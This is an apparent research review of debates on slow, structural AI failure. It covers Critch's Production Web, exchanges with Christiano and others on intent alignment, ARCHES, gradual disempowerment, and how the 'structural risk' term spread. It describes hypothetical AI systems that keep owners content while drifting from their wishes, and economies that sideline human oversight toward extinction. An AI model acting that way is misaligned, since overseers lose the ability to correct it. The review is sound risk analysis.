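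That is why Critch wrote them. He wanted to draw attention to processes he called robust and agent-agnostic, which tend to reach the same outcome whichever people or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, and the people at the front may change. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

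Processes like this usually persist because something corrects deviations, much as a thermostat does. In the Production Web, competition corrects them by removing any company that falls behind in automation. Critch considered Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective fairly similar to his own, but thought they had paid little attention to such control loops. He thought it was valuable and probably necessary both to give every AI system a strong preference against sidelining people and to reduce the competitive pressure or find ways for companies to cooperate more. But he complained that few technical researchers concerned about extinction were working on competition and cooperation between companies.

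### Where an aligned firm would stop serving its shareholders

Kosoy replied that the story described ordinary misalignment, not a new kind of problem, because the management software in it fails to pursue the goals of the people who own and use it.

Christiano pressed the same point with a series of questions. A company whose AI systems all served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. It would still have to do something with the proceeds, and he asked when it would start using them against the shareholders' interests. He asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board what was going wrong. He also asked why machines that worked for people would put less effort into securing food and oxygen, when these ran short, than into powering their own factories.

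There is no good answer to this view in Critch's story as he first told it. He wrote that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce profitable business practices. When Christiano said this amounted to calling the companies misaligned, Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned."

In the comments, Critch offered a better version. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct any decision they dislike. These meetings slow the company down, and its rivals hold fewer of them, so the board tells the system to act without asking more and more often. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes all the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, perhaps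 partly because competition law makes it hard for rivals to do so. The system follows its instructions throughout, and Critch attributes the company's drift away from human values to the boards' failure to bargain with each other.

Christiano disagreed, because he thought that a system which keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. In his view, if daily checks are the only way to stop a system from acting against its owners, it was never aligned. He added that one would expect this outcome if people made no progress on alignment and put existing machine learning into such a company.

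Christiano and Critch were partly using the word "aligned" differently. Christiano asked whether a system was aligned, while Critch asked how aligned it was, and thought it dangerous to treat a score very close to 1 as exactly 1. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to companies only if many small departures from what people want compound and nobody corrects them along the way. Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment, but he placed the systems in the story very low on the scale because they could do something much better for their owners, knew it, and didn't care.

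Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement might be about the meetings, and how much work it takes to correct a system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, then a system that needs occasional correction is only slightly misaligned, and a board that gives up the meetings is responding to competition. If each correction takes a large part of the effort it took to train the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected corrections to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market. Companies like these did not yet exist, so neither Christiano nor Critch had evidence about them.

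Christiano had asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has argued for thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind, doubted that companies had that goal. In practice they try to raise the value of their shares. A company can do this by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, by locking in and exploiting customers, some of whom own its stock, or by destroying a competitor that many of its shareholders have invested in.

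Drexler's examples show that the instructions people give to companies are already a poor measure of what those people want, even when an AI system interprets the instructions correctly. A system that raised the share price as the board asked could still harm every shareholder. Christiano's view still holds if "aligned" means aligned with the shareholders as people, who want clean air as well as dividends. But then somebody has to build systems that serve more than the formal objective of the company that buys them, and the company might not want to buy one.

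### How much it costs to keep human values

Even if every AI system serves its owner, competition could remove human values from the economy by favoring owners who care only about growth over owners who care about those values. Christiano thought this effect was real but far too weak to matter. People could live safely and well on a tiny fraction of what a fast-growing economy produces, and owners who wanted that could invest the rest as aggressively as anyone else.

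In a hypothetical example, two firms start with equal wealth, and each earns 30 per cent a year on whatever it has reinvested. The first firm spends part of its returns on human ends, such as its owners' health, their children or a park, and reinvests the rest, while the second reinvests all its returns.

| Share of returns the first firm spends on human ends | Its growth per year | Its share of the two firms' wealth after 20 years | After 100 years |
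|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 28.5% | 44% | 24% |
| 50% | 15% | 8% | less than 0.001% |

If the first firm sets aside 5 per cent of its returns for people, it is still nearly as large as its rival after 20 years. By then it is about 150 times richer than when it started, so it can spend 150 times as much on people each year. From the 22nd year onwards, it spends more on them each year than it would have if it had set aside 50 per cent from the beginning. At 50 per cent, it has almost no market share left within a generation.

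The number of years matters less than the amount of growth. If the second firm has grown by a factor of G and the first spends a fraction c of its returns, the first firm's wealth is roughly G^−c times the second's. When the second firm has grown 10,000-fold, which takes about 35 years here, a firm that spends 5 per cent of its returns still holds about 40 per cent of their joint wealth. In a similar example, Christiano estimated that if the average person saved 99 per cent of their income and he saved 95 per cent, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. With compounding, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his case. He added that taxes usually move far more wealth than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

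Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when companies and countries race to automate and cooperation takes time. The boards in his scenario give up speed rather than money. If regular meetings with human directors halved a company's returns, it would be in the bottom row of the table even if it spent nothing on parks. Only an agreement with its rival to accept the slower rate could help it. Each firm would then keep half of their joint wealth, but either could gain by breaking the deal. If the meetings reduced returns by only 5 per cent, the firms would hardly need a deal.

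The table also leaves out the use of force. A firm with 8 per cent of the wealth can look after its owners very well as long as the other firm respects its property. Christiano accepted that competition could do serious harm through war or insecure property rights, and said that if these were the main dangers, people should be discussing treaties to prevent them.

To explain how the growth-minded owners might win, Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group comes to value efficiency above everything else and makes that culture more productive, too gradually to alarm anyone. The other culture falls behind and allows a similar group to develop. Owners who simply want more influence find they can get it most easily by copying these groups or investing in them, and the groups cooperate well with each other because they all want the same thing.

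Christiano asked why the producers would cooperate. If the United States and China both make widgets, an American manufacturer that freely shares its methods with Chinese ones will lose money, so competition should select against sharing. He asked for one concrete example of cooperation that would let the producers overwhelm the cultures they came from. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. Such a deal is possible, but that doesn't show that producers would make one more easily than governments or human owners would. Critch then said he planned to collect the main confusions into a new post. Judging from the exchange, Critch had shown how a large cost could lead to slow failure, but not that the cost would be large.

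### Who would negotiate

Even a large loss of capability need not lead to disaster if competitors can agree to share it. Kosoy described Critch's case for technical research on such agreements as she understood it. Any alignment method will make a system somewhat less capable, so companies under pressure will choose capability over alignment. AI systems designed to cooperate could strike deals that let all of them stay aligned. Once people know how to build such systems, companies will want them because the deals will also be profitable.

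She saw merit in the argument but thought it omitted a shortcut. If people can already build an AI system that does what its user wants, they can ask it to design a cooperative one. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw some chance that others would do the same. She thought it plausible that the cooperation problem would reduce to aligning one system with one user, but said the question needed more research. She also allowed that AI systems with different users might fall into a tragedy of the commons, which designers might be able to prevent.

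Another commenter asked Critch much the same thing. Several automated chief executives would presumably see the danger independently, so why wouldn't one of them propose an agreement to its board and then approach the other companies? Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but thought that one that could run a large company should at least recognise a deal worth making.

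Kosoy's shortcut is weakest on timing, because people would have to trust AI systems with this work before competition pushed them into using systems they couldn't trust. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* rejects a related hope, that current alignment is already good enough for an automated alignment researcher to take over. If that is right, researchers in 2026 could not yet hand the design of cooperation to AI systems and assume the result would be sound.

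Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, expected governments to do much of the negotiating. A few powers control most of the AI industry, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If each government had an honest AI adviser that was good at forecasting, the adviser would warn its leaders that uncontrolled competition was likely to kill them too. Shulman thought these governments were few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He estimated that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove well over half of the risk.

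Critch estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that two or more cultures would each give up control of their technology this century, step by step, until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at 3 per cent at most. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

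One commenter tried to construct a disaster with mostly aligned systems and no reckless leaders. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are good at strategy. The systems sincerely recommend automatic retaliation as the best deterrent and explain the plan to their leaders, who agree. Something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so bad at predicting the result. The commenter answered that leaders might see the systems do well at many other tasks and assume they were good at this one too, especially if a rival was about to deploy its own. This is probably the best counterexample in the exchange, since the systems are trying to do what their users want and fail through incompetence. However, it describes a sudden war, and an example of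 slow failure would need mistakes that accumulate unnoticed for years.

Shulman also doubted that technical research on groups of AI systems would help much. He thought that aligned systems could do that research once they were clever enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. Intent alignment would not solve those problems either, because developers would have to agree before they had trustworthy AI systems to advise them.

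### Where another technical researcher would help most

Critch said he would not try to move existing alignment researchers to other problems unless they were naturally interested. He was advising people who had not yet chosen a research area. He argued that companies will pay for work on intent alignment because they want their products to do what customers ask, whereas no company is responsible for harm that arises between companies. He therefore thought an additional researcher should work on how AI systems and their owners can bargain with each other.

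Christiano doubted that companies would pay for enough of the right work. Few people were working on the hard parts of alignment in 2021, so a handful more could make a large difference. Even if companies invested heavily later, they would struggle to build a research field quickly, and AI might advance too fast for them to start from nothing. He also expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, kept the board content and passed the best audits people could understand. Greenblatt's complaints five years later concern roughly this kind of product, which companies sell and customers use even though its work is sometimes worse than it looks. David Krueger, Critch's co-author on a long research agenda, also disagreed with him here. Krueger did not think economic incentives would solve intent alignment well enough or soon enough.

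In a 2020 issue of a newsletter he edited, Shah summarised an essay in which Dafoe described the structural risks of a world with many AI systems, then compared work on these risks with work on intent alignment. He gave a 10 per cent chance that failures of intent alignment would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if nobody concerned about the long-term future worked to prevent them. He was inclined to consider structural risks about as important, and he thought they were much more neglected. He guessed that people in the effective altruism community put 10 to 100 times more effort into intent alignment, with an even wider gap among those with technical skills.

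He argued that the same amount of work would probably achieve more in intent alignment, because it was a single technical problem with much less uncertainty, though its contours were still unclear. He thought structural risks were varied and uncertain enough that researchers would first have to build expertise in many areas. On balance, he was unsure which to recommend to someone with a computer science background, and he leaned towards governance for people with more general skills.

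By 2021, after reading Critch's and Christiano's stories together, he leaned slightly towards thinking that additional technical research would do more good in intent alignment than in coordination. He thought that, for any one person, which subject they found more interesting mattered more. This is a judgement about where engineers are most useful, and it is compatible with coordination being half of the problem. In the earlier newsletter he had written that humanity seemed to have dealt with problems between many actors through governance and regulation, without relying much on technical research, and that he expected this to continue.

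## The view that the division left technical work undone

An AI system can do exactly what its owner wants while nobody else can tell what it is doing. A rival company might then refuse to make a deal with the owner, and a regulator might have to take the owner's word that all is well. Making the system serve its owner better would not solve either problem. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) set out a technical agenda that covers such problems. If they are right, some of the engineering that could prevent slow failure lies outside intent alignment, and giving alignment to engineers and structural problems to governance researchers would leave that engineering undone.

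### Many people and many AI systems

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as people delegating tasks to AI systems, and they sort cases by how many people and how many systems take part. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Their agenda's 29 research directions fall into four groups, shown here with a simple example of each.

| Who delegates | To one AI system | To many AI systems |
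|---|---|---|
| One person or united institution | A manager has a system plan delivery routes (12 directions) | The manager runs a fleet of delivery robots that can get in each other's way (8 directions) |
| Several people or institutions | Two laboratories share control of a powerful system, and either can shut it down (5 directions) | Self-driving cars from different makers carry different passengers on the same road (4 directions) |

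Intent alignment deals with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger say the same of most technical research that people cited as relevant to catastrophes from AI. They reviewed five earlier technical agendas, published between 2014 and 2018, and found that four did not directly address systems that serve several parties. The fifth touched on the subject in a section about law and ethics. This gap in the research therefore predates the 2019 essay on structural risk, though the essay may have given people a reason not to fill it.

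Critch and Krueger doubt that any powerful system would serve just one party for long. Outsiders would want some control over it, and its creators might fall out once they saw what it could do. The creators could make money by selling copies, and other laboratories would try to build their own. Success with one person and one system would therefore soon lead to a world of many people and many systems.

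The agenda also gives both sides of the debate over whether that world needs new technical methods. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms interacted to cause one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Critch and Krueger also ask what would happen if half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. They do not predict which side will prove right, and conclude only that it would be wise to work out technical methods before the world becomes unstable enough to need them.

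The flash crash was sudden, so it is a poor model of slow failure. The agenda's account of economic displacement is a closer model, and it resembles Critch's later Production Web. In that account, humans have nothing left to trade with the automated companies, and so have no influence over what they do. There may be no coordinated safety measures for the machine economy, because no one in particular deployed it. People who stop working may also become physically and mentally weaker, and so less able to manage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking attention span, literacy and numeracy to catch such a decline early.

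### Technical questions that intent alignment leaves open

One of the four research directions for many people and many systems is to work out how much computing power, data or other capacity a group would need to build an AI system that humanity could not stop. A regulator could use the answer to decide which laboratories must register and accept audits, much as some American farm regulations apply only above a certain level of production or fuel storage. Researchers could begin by measuring how many more games a system wins when it has extra computing power. Critch and Krueger warn that developers might then stay just below the threshold, as drivers do with a speed limit.

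Another direction concerns norms that nobody has fully written down. For example, a self-driving car has to protect its passenger well enough to keep the customer, respect other vehicles and avoid joining thousands of similar cars in a traffic jam. A related security problem is how to stop one party from modifying its own AI system in a way that endangers everyone else who deals with that system. Critch and Krueger compare this to an employer's worry that somebody could drug an employee who controls the company bank account.

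The direction closest to slow failure is the search for what they call human-compatible equilibria, meaning roles in which nobody would gain much by replacing a person with an AI system. In their example, Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors pay specialists to raise their search rankings, so she lets a specialist firm choose her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets it write the headlines, and eventually every post. She loses her role as a writer even though the firm does what she asks at each step.

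Critch and Krueger study this mathematically, starting with a game in which two players each submit a computer program to act for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would replace her program after seeing the other one. This differs from the more familiar Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy, because here the players consider replacing the whole agent. Researchers would include a person by writing a program that predicts how she behaves towards a particular AI system. If that program and the AI system are in equilibrium, and the predictions are very good, her position is fairly secure.

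She might lose it because she is slow, because she makes worse decisions, or because she cannot show anyone the contents of her mind. The last problem matters because Critch proved in 2019 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate by proving things about each other's future actions, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally gain by betraying the other. A person can't offer such a proof, so the machines in a highly cooperative economy might leave people out simply because they could not verify that people were trustworthy. Better models of human behaviour might let AI systems judge when to trust a person. Critch and Krueger add that the same research could help AI systems form stable networks that work badly for humans.

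This is a technical question about slow failure that perfect intent alignment would not answer. But a good model of Alice helps her only if the obstacle is trust. If she is slower and worse at the job, the model will be further evidence that her clients should replace her. Critch and Krueger mention a trivial game that rewards a player only for being human, and ask whether anything less artificial would protect people. A law that reserves certain decisions for humans would work much like that game, and writing such a law is governance work.

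### Critch's ratings of research fields

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten existing fields by how much new contributions would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective and wrote that he essentially had not deferred to other researchers' judgement. All the scores are out of ten, and a high neglect score means a field gets too little attention.

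| Field | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for the effects of AI systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | How to make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | How to make automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
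| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | How to keep a system from doing incidental harm | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How to train several systems that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | How a system can learn what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
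| Out-of-distribution robustness | How to keep a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Preference learning, which is central to much work on intent alignment, shares the lowest score. Critch argued that companies would use it to build products people want and advertisements they click on. He thought progress in alignment generally did little for existential safety, because it would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties.

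Critch's low score for multi-agent reinforcement learning is more surprising, because he worried about groups of AI systems. He expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Even the most promising part of the field, which teaches competing systems to cooperate, might help them cooperate without people. Interpretability shares the top score, although he classed it as involving one person and one AI system. He hoped that countries and companies would reach agreements more easily if they could see into each other's AI systems.

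Critch's scores therefore depend less on how many systems a field studies than on whether its results would help outsiders govern AI. He called public pressure on AI companies a "governance demand" and argued that researchers could make a demand credible by showing in advance how to meet it. If the necessary algorithm is ten years away, a company can say nobody knows how to do what the public wants. This excuse is much weaker when the algorithm is one year away, and weaker still when somebody has published it.

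Critch bases his case for accountability on a comparison with drug companies. Most companies are not allowed to create synthetic viruses, and those that are must prove they can handle them safely and must allow outside audits. In 2020, AI companies faced no similar requirements for experiments in their own laboratories. Critch gave accountability only 3 out of 10 for educational value because so little technical work on it existed.

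He favoured computational social choice because he expected that, if alignment succeeded, companies would sell aligned systems widely and society would become too complicated and fast for people to follow. People would then need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He thought leaving the design of those algorithms to future AI systems would be a terrible idea, because people who had not studied the questions themselves could not check the answers. This argument is the best reply to the shortcut Kosoy proposed the following year, in which people ask an aligned system to design cooperative ones.

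In the comments, Christiano challenged the ratings. Critch was assuming that a company releases a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so that better research only brings the release forward. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so a company might respond to progress in reliability by releasing a slower but safer system. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in practice that he could treat it as the only factor, but neither offered data.

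Christiano also thought that existing institutions could do much of what Critch wanted. Firms and governments could use aligned AI systems, and systems that represented individual people could take part in markets or democracies. He agreed that institutions would need to improve and called this one of the most important things anyone could work on, but he did not expect the work to look like AI research or think computer scientists were the best people to do it. Another commenter replied that experiments with AI systems in social dilemmas might reveal a harmful way of coordinating that a new regulation could prevent. The commenter thought it was too early to assume that governing AI would require only the improvements that good government needs anyway.

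In a later reply, Critch wrote that giving everyone a more powerful assistant would not automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its decline. He wanted AI systems that fit into society, which meant building them so that outsiders could see they were beneficial and fair. He noted that Dafoe would call the danger "structural risk", a term from governance research, and said that people should apply it to the internal structure of an AI system as well as to the society around it.

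The argument that technical work remained undone does not depend on his harsh verdict on alignment. A method that lets two rival companies verify each other's systems could be worth developing even if preference learning deserved a higher rating than he gave it.

### Structural risk as negligence

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI by Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, includes a version of the Production Web. The danger in that scenario comes from a network of companies, so a researcher who examined only one misaligned system would miss much of it. But Critch and Russell, though both technical researchers, did not expect engineering to be enough. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, they call regulatory foresight and coordination the key to prevention.

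Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticized the older categories and argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to everyone else unless regulation stopped them. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he thought most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Neither word describes this kind of negligence, because "misuse" suggests that people intend harm and "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it. The Uber crash illustrates his point, since the company had weakened several protections at once, though nobody there wanted to hurt anyone.

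Many commenters thought "accident" already covered negligence. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better, because "accident" might suggest that developers only needed to be more careful, when their incentives discouraged care. Both have a point, since a careless company can escape blame if the label emphasises incentives, but blaming the company can leave those incentives unchanged.

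Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wanted to keep a distinction between an AI system that kills people against its designers' wishes and one that kills people as its designers intended, because newcomers tend to assume that people worried about AI mean the latter. But he agreed that accidents and misuse were poor categories for the most extreme risks. In his example, two countries, neither of them necessarily a villain, each tell an AI system to win a war. Both systems do as their generals ask, and the crossfire wipes out humanity.

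In the comment most relevant to research, David Johnston wrote that a solution to the alignment problem seemed to address accidents but not structural risk. He thought that reducing structural risk mainly required understanding which actions were dangerous and stopping others from taking them. Of these two tasks, mainly the first needs technical researchers. Krueger put a good deal of hope in coordination, and thought people would find it much easier to agree never to build artificial general intelligence than to agree to wait until it was safe. In his post, he makes a strong argument for taking incentives seriously but says little about what engineers should build.

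### Measuring and protecting human influence

Two years later Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses remedies in more detail. Kulveit, Krueger and their colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. They propose research on how to measure the loss of human influence, limit AI's influence, strengthen people's influence and align society as a whole.

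Kulveit and colleagues start with measurement because the usual statistics could look excellent while people lost control. Output and even incomes might rise as a growing part of the economy served AI systems. They would therefore track AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content AI systems produce and testing how well a model can sway people's emotions or invent an ideology. The complexity of new laws could roughly indicate whether citizens can still understand them.

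Some of these measures need little more than a good statistics office, but others raise technical problems. Suppose a manager approves 200 purchases a day that an AI system has picked. The records show a human decision for each purchase, but the manager may never reject one. To find out who is really deciding, a researcher could add some poor choices to the list and count how many the manager rejects. Testing whether the AI system is aligned would not answer this question, because the system might be picking exactly the purchases the manager wants.

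The proposals for limiting AI are mostly laws and norms, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own and progressive taxes on their revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect these to work mainly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and countries that adopt strict rules alone may be overtaken by countries whose citizens have less power. Taxes could also make people more dependent on the state's goodwill. As the paper describes, if citizens come to live on AI profits that the state hands out, the state gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their work.

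To strengthen human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. They would also require AI systems to produce work that people can understand. Intent alignment would supply much of what a good delegate needs, but it would not settle how millions of delegates should bargain with each other or what should happen when some people can afford better ones. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct control is always an improvement, since a direct democracy would be more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

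Their most ambitious proposal is "ecosystem alignment", which means understanding how to keep human values and agency in a society where people, institutions and AI systems affect one another. They say it goes beyond aligning individual systems, which leaves out society, and beyond traditional institutional design, which assumes that all the actors are human. They hope to draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. If they are right, neither alignment researchers nor governance researchers could do the work alone. But ecosystem alignment is still closer to the name of a missing field than to a research programme, because they say what the field should explain but give no model, experiment or test of success.

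### Whether people would push back

This work would matter less if societies corrected themselves. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, political movements and counter-movements, and large differences between countries to make events depart from any smooth trend.

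Jedlička's most useful point is that people may react to advanced AI before it arrives, because they respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour of bankruptcy, for example, can ruin a sound bank if depositors believe it and rush to withdraw their money. He calls a sudden break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from these reactions as well as from the technology itself.

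The charge that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition is partly unfair. They discuss strikes, boycotts, protests, coups and soldiers who refuse orders, and they argue that AI would weaken these checks. Employers give in to a strike because they need the workers, and rulers fear a mutiny because they need the soldiers. A critic would have to show that people will use their power before they lose it, or find new kinds of power that do not depend on being needed. Jedlička's point about anticipation gives some reason to expect the first, and it is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' paper, where they say that people can still intervene.

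His history of weapons is less encouraging. He uses it to show that society and technology shape each other, and he quotes the view that an invention only opens a door, which people then decide whether to walk through. But in his account, the success of the atomic bomb persuaded governments to put far more money into military science. That choice sped the technology up. Public alarm about AI could slow its adoption, or it could convince each government that it must automate before its rivals do.

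To resist early, people would also need to recognize what they were resisting. In Christiano's version of slow failure, well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, and rising incomes give them little reason to protest. If Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on how people interpret what is happening to them, a trustworthy measure of human influence becomes more valuable, because it could show them that they were losing control while strikes and votes still worked.

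## Who used the accidents, misuse and structure taxonomy

The 2019 taxonomy could have led technical researchers to leave slow failure to others only if they knew about it and used it to divide up the work. Papers, forum discussions and course reading lists show that people in both AI governance and technical alignment used the taxonomy, but these are only examples, so they cannot show what proportion of users came from each field.

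Krueger pointed out that machine learning researchers had already distinguished accidents from misuse in a 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe later added the third category, structure, and thanked both OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute for institutional support.

### Papers and forum posts

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to develop the idea, and it proposes a classification of structural risks. The table lists it with four other works that used the term.

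| Year | Who used the term | Institution and field | Connection to slow failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Critch | University of California, Berkeley; technical | Compared it with the competitive process behind the Production Web |
| 2022 | Clarke and Whittlestone | GovAI (Clarke); governance | Listed part 1 of Christiano's post as a risk with structural causes |
| 2023 | Krueger | University of Cambridge; technical | Applied it to most existential risk from AI, without singling out slow failure |
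| 2024 | Kilian | Transformative Futures Institute and Florida Atlantic University; foresight and policy | Applied it to people gradually handing decisions to AI |
| 2025 | Shah and colleagues | Google DeepMind; technical | Gave gradual loss of control as an example |

Technical researchers wrote three of the five, and two of those three connected the term with slow failure. This counts against the claim that only governance researchers adopted the term. However, Dafoe co-wrote the DeepMind paper, so it is not an independent case.

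Critch did not need the term to reach his view. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he credits several earlier writers besides Zwetsloot and Dafoe, including the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In 2016, Alexander described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. The idea is very close to the Production Web, and Alexander published it three years before the essay on structural risk.

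Krueger wrote in January 2023 that he was "shocked and amazed and dismayed" that more people, even in the AI safety community, did not see the risk as structural. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Scott Emmons asked where the word "structural" came from, because the related work he knew used "systemic". Another reader had learned the term from the 2019 essay, through a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals.

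Clarke and Whittlestone's post seems to have had technical readers too. The forum where it appeared lists later posts that link to it, and four of those posts date from 2023 and 2024. One is Krueger's, two are about how difficult alignment is, and the fourth is about what the first human-level AI will look like and how things might go wrong. The sample is tiny and skewed, since it covers only LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and alignment is a favourite subject on LessWrong.

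### Kilian's classification

Kilian credits the term to "AI governance researchers" and says research on structural risk is limited, except on strategic weapons and rapid social change. Kilian's classification starts with Clarke's two groups and adds a third for feedback loops.

The first category covers existing conditions that make AI more dangerous. Software developers, for instance, have a strong habit of publishing their work. If they publish a powerful model with an undetected flaw, a country may build the flaw into its defence systems. The second category covers ways AI changes society, such as when recommendation algorithms gradually make people's tastes more extreme and predictable. The third covers causes that strengthen each other. For example, China removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted exports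 of advanced chips, and China responded by speeding up its own chip industry.

Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem, and also holds that all structural risks involve feedback loops. If so, the structural category contains both accidents and misuse, and an analyst who assigns a risk to one of them is mostly choosing which cause to count as first.

In Kilian's version of slow failure, businesses and governments let AI systems take over more complicated choices because this saves effort, and each time they give up a little control. For example, intelligence agencies have far more data than their analysts can read, so an agency might use an AI system to pick out the patterns that deserve attention. Analysts would study those patterns and the agency would collect more data about them, which would make the system more likely to pick them again. Eventually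 it may be hard to tell whether the government or the system is setting the agency's priorities.

Kilian cites Christiano here, but the two describe different problems. Christiano worried that AI systems would pursue crude measures of what people want, whereas Kilian worries that they will narrow the range of options people consider. Kilian supports this by contrasting unpredictable humans with "inherently deterministic" AI systems. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a system that picks at random from a few options can still narrow people's choices if those options stay the same.

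The paper also names trust, power and incentives as the main drivers of structural risk, and traces each from the individual to the global level. Kilian approaches the taxonomy from the policy side but still treats modelling as part of the work, recommending scenario exercises and computer simulations to study how the drivers interact.

### Course reading lists

AGI Safety Fundamentals was an introductory course that a Cambridge effective altruism group ran mainly for people with technical backgrounds. One cohort in 2021 had about 150 participants. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of the course's syllabus, requires the 2019 essay in the eighth and last week, which is largely about governance. It requires Christiano's *What failure looks like* in week 3 and Critch's Production Web post in week 4, both under the heading "Threat models". The next two weeks cover ways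 to train AI systems with human help, including debate.

Anyone who followed this list would have studied slow failure, as a reason to do alignment research, about a month before reading about structural risk. The term "structural risk" appears with the governance material, as the first view of the division of labour would predict. But slow failure remains with the technical material, which is evidence against a handoff.

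*AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the outline for early 2022, no longer lists the 2019 essay among the core readings. Students learned about governance mainly from a 2020 essay by Dafoe and three other works. In the version that preceded the 2023 course, Richard Ngo, who compiled the curriculum, also dropped the 2019 essay from the optional readings. The taxonomy still appeared there in one discussion question, which asked how worried students were about misuse, structural and accident risk.

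Ngo explained in the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that "accident" in Dafoe's sense included the misalignment risks that took up most of the course. Ngo seldom used the word, because an AI system that misbehaves deliberately is quite unlike a standard accident. Krueger also disliked the word, but for a different reason.

More surprisingly, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay is also missing from the core readings of a governance course, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, which include Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and an article by Zwetsloot on competing for technical talent. By then the course dealt mostly with practical questions, such as how to regulate the most capable models, control the supply of AI chips and verify international agreements.

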